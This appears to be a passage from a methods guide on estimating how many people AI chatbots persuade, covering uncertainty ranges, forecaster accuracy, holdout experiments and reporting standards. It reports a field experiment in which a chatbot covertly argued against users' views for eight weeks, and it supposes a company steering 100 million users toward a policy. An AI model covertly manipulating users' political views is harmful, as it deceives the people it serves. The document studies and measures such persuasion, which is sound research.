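Shrinkage also goes wrong if the record concerns a different kind of intervention. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income moved support by 21 points, with a standard error of about 2. Combining that with the nudge-unit record would give 10.9 points, a poor estimate for either a letter or a conversation. The experimental result and the nudge-unit record differ by nearly seven times their combined uncertainty, a strong sign that they shouldn't be combined. Other chatbot experiments would be a better comparison. One of them found an effect of about 20 points, so shrinking toward it would change almost nothing. Shrinkage corrects for luck in an experimental result, but not for the difference between a paid conversation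 and ordinary use.

### Multiplying ranges

Forecasters often multiply one best guess for each factor and publish the product as a single number. They should multiply ranges instead. Suppose the forecast has four uncertain factors (exposure, effect, persistence and offset), and the true value of each could be up to three times higher or lower than the best guess. The product could be wrong by as much as 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times either way, but only if all four guesses err by the maximum in the same direction, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent.

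On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and independent errors add as squares:

**combined factor = exp( √( (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)² ) )**

Here each f is the factor by which a guess could be too high or too low. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the square root is √(4 × 1.10²) ≈ 2.20, and exp(2.20) ≈ 9. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. A best guess of 100,000 people, as in the invented example at the start, becomes a range from about 11,000 to 900,000.

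The best guess is also lower than the average outcome. The forecast is 800,000 people too low if the truth is nine times higher, but only 89,000 too high if the truth is nine times lower. If each range covers 95% of the possibilities and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average outcome is about 190,000 people. An official budgeting for the expected harm should use that figure, and one who wants the typical case should use 100,000.

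The factor with the widest range accounts for most of the uncertainty in the forecast. If one factor is uncertain by ten times and the other three by 1.5 times, their product is uncertain by about eleven times. Measuring those three perfectly would only reduce that to ten times. For most claims about AI persuasion, the most uncertain factor is exposure or persistence, so a larger survey experiment would do little to narrow the forecast.

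This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. People who trust a chatbot may both use it more and believe it more, so a forecaster who underestimates trust would underestimate both factors, which widens the range toward 81 times. A share also can't exceed 100%, so if the best guess is that 40% of an effect lasts, the true share can't be three times as high. And if an effect might be zero or negative, its range can't be expressed as a multiple. In these cases a forecaster can run a simulation that draws a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together, repeat it 10,000 times, and report the middle 95% of the results.

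### Checking the total against a field experiment

A forecast about chatbots in everyday use should agree with what researchers have measured in everyday use. Consider a chatbot with 100 million users whose owner wants to change their views on basic income. The figures below scale up results from Velez and colleagues:

| Method | Shift in support (pp) | People out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Assume everyone has an open persuasive conversation | 21 | 21 million |
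| Assume 51% of people do | 10.7 | 10.7 million |
| Use the measured effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 1 million (−1.6 million to 3.7 million) |

The second row shows what a careful forecaster might have calculated before the field experiment from the survey result and the correct exposure rate. This estimate is about ten times the measured effect and far above the top of the interval. The error comes from treating a passing remark like a whole conversation.

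The lower end of the interval in the last row means that 1.6 million people moved away from the side the chatbot argued. The three-question opinion scale gives a more precise estimate. On that scale, the covert effect was 0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 9% of the open conversation's effect, and 9% of 21 points is about 2 points, or 2 million people, with an interval from about zero to 4 million. Both calculations rule out 21 million for this kind of persuasion.

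Even the field result doesn't transfer directly to a real chatbot. The covert chatbot argued against each user's view, so the 1 million people would include some who moved toward the policy and others who moved away from it, and much of that movement would cancel out in a vote. A company that wanted the policy to pass would argue only one side, and the experiment gives only a rough idea of how well that would work.

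The 1 point also comes from survey answers rather than actual votes. Velez and colleagues treated support on a survey question as a vote in an imaginary referendum and counted neutral answers as votes against, but many neutral people would stay at home in a real one. Ordinary users, unlike the participants, aren't paid to chat, and a company that tried this on 100 million people would face consequences, such as news coverage and rival campaigns, that an experiment on 3,160 people could not produce. The experiment is the best available check, but its interval understates how uncertain a forecast for another chatbot, subject or country would be.

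### Who predicts effects well?

Some parts of a forecast rest on judgment, such as the experts' deflators for advertisements. Researchers have tested such judgments by asking people to predict experimental results before seeing them.

DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to predict the average effect of the nudge-unit trials. The forecasters knew how the study worked and that about 17% of the control groups took the desired action, but most of them guessed far too high:

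| Forecasters | Median forecast (pp) |
|---|---|
| All 237 | 4.0 |
| 86 researchers who had never run a field experiment | 5.0 |
| 42 researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 |
| 28 staff of nudge units | 1.95 |
| Actual average | 1.4 |

The nudge-unit staff did well because they knew this kind of trial, not because they were better forecasters in general. For published trials, they guessed 3.3 points when the actual figure was 8.7, and the median guess among all forecasters was closer, at 6. Each group seems to have extrapolated from the results it saw most often. For the same reason, someone who reads mainly survey experiments about AI is likely to overestimate its effect in ordinary use.

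*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast predicted the actual effects fairly well. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. The paper recommends shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people with a good record. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), the average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. A forecaster who needs a deflator should therefore ask many people, average their answers, and then reduce the result.

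Professional persuaders aren't good at predicting which messages will work, which is a different skill from predicting the size of a message's effect. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 real messages on 21 issues and asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance, and experience made no meaningful difference. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the professionals said they were directly involved in developing messages. Their one advantage over the public was a more realistic expectation of how much people can be persuaded. A campaign consultant's opinion that a chatbot's script is unusually persuasive is therefore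 weak evidence that it is.

Megastudies allow a stricter test of forecasts. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, define one as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once, on one large sample and with the same objective measure of success. Because the treatments share a control group and an outcome, forecasters can't blame a wrong prediction on differences between studies. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested interventions in 63 countries, and researchers asked academics and the public to predict the results for the American participants. Academics predicted effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did. But no group predicted effects on actual behavior, a task that contributed to planting trees, more accurately than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work.

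*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing simple statistical models with forecasts from five earlier studies, including two megastudies and the nudge-unit trials. A forecast of no effect is hard to beat when most effects are close to zero. Anyone who forecasts that AI will change behavior should show that their method beats a forecast of no effect on past cases.

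Forecasters can overestimate a treatment's effect even after learning that it failed. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were too optimistic about a trial that found no effect, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to information that the treatment was ineffective. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and members of the public predicted the effects of seven messages. Their forecasts correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects.

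A population-scale claim also needs a forecast of what would happen without AI, and expertise may not help much with that either. UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments during the COVID-19 pandemic in which academics forecast trends such as polarization and life satisfaction every month for a year. They had three years of past data, but the article concludes that expert knowledge does not transfer easily to predicting the future.

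### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now predict many experimental results about as well as people can. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, as good as or better than human forecasters. But they systematically overestimated the size of the effects and were less accurate for megastudies. As with the laboratory results discussed earlier, a high correlation helps someone choose between treatments but doesn't show how many people a treatment will affect.

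Newer models are better at predicting the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Eva Vivalt gave six models detailed plans for experiments whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. The 80% ranges from five of the six models were also well calibrated, containing the reported result 75% to 83% of the time. Where no record of similar trials exists, a forecaster could use such predictions as a starting point for shrinkage.

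However, the typical error is larger than many of the effects that matter here, including the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. For a yes-or-no choice that divides people evenly, an error of 0.053 SD is about 2.7 percentage points, or 2.7 million people out of 100 million. The test also covered only results that researchers had described clearly in advance and later reported, about a tenth of the questions Vivalt started with. Such experiments may be the easiest to forecast.

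Experiments on social and political subjects may be harder to predict. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), predictions were 78% accurate across 276 field experiments, but less accurate for those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model may have encountered some of the results in training. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that simulated participants can give realistic survey answers without changing them after a treatment the way real people would.

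### Experiments at full scale

Forecasters have to rely on judgment because nobody has measured the effect in the population they care about. Companies that run chatbots could measure much of it by keeping a small random group of users on the old version when they introduce a feature, such as long-term memory or a new way of answering political questions, and comparing that group with other users months later.

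The holdout group has to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point in an evenly divided choice, a company would need to hold out about 20,000 users and compare them with a much larger group. For a shift of 0.1 points, which is still 100,000 people out of 100 million, it would need to hold out about 2 million. Facebook's turnout experiment had this problem because its control group was only 1% of users. The company would also need to know everyone's outcome. Public records show whether Americans voted but not for whom, so researchers would have to survey people about their vote choice or assign whole areas to one version and compare their election results.

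Users held out from a chatbot's new version can switch to a rival's chatbot or hear the new version's arguments from friends. Comparing them with users who have the new version therefore measures the effect of one company's feature given everything else people can use. A regulator needs to know this effect when deciding whether to restrict the feature.

Outside researchers can't withhold AI from randomly chosen users, but they can randomize encouragement to use it. For example, they might offer a free subscription to randomly chosen people and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose the offer raises regular use from 40% to 60% and support for a policy by 0.4 percentage points. Dividing 0.4 by the 0.2 increase in use, as with exposure in the covert chatbot experiment, gives an effect of 2 points among the people who took up AI because of the offer. Because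 the offer changes AI use for only a fifth of the sample, the researchers need 25 times as many participants as they would if it changed everyone's.

Logs could replace guesses about exposure, which usually cause the most trouble in a forecast. Velez and colleagues needed such logs to learn how rarely their covert arguments reached people. A log should count people as well as conversations. If 100 million users have 50 conversations a month each and 1% concern politics, that is 50 million political conversations. They could come from 1 million people who discuss politics every time or from 50 million who do so once, and the two groups would probably respond very differently to persuasion. Companies could publish these counts without releasing anyone's messages, much as Anthropic did for its election figures. But logs alone don't show an effect, because people who often discuss politics with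 a chatbot differ in many ways from those who never do.

Researchers should measure outcomes on the date the claim is about, since the early campaign effects that Kalla and Broockman found had largely faded by election day. Late measurement is expensive because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. If only 14% of an effect remains after ten months, as in the contest between AI and human persuaders, researchers need about 50 times as many participants to detect it as on the first day. Some participants will also drop out, which will bias the results if persuaded and unpersuaded people leave at different rates.

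Megastudies could test many versions of a chatbot at once, for example to find which replies best help lonely people. Their results still need shrinkage. If 20 versions are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points, luck alone will make the best-looking version appear about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. Testing that version again on new people gives an unbiased estimate.

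### What a published claim should report

Readers can judge a population-scale claim only if its authors show the calculation. A published claim should include:

- the population, the outcome and the date to which the number applies;
- the experimental effect with its interval, in percentage points where the outcome is a choice, and what the control group received;
- how many people the treatment would reach, how often, and whether this comes from logs or a guess;
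- how much of the effect remains on the stated date, and which study supports that;
- what people would have seen or done without the AI, and how rivals might respond;
- the record of similar interventions, including unpublished ones, and how far it moved the estimate;
- a range for the final number, with the factor that contributes most to its width;
- any field result that the forecast should match, and what later data would show it to be wrong.
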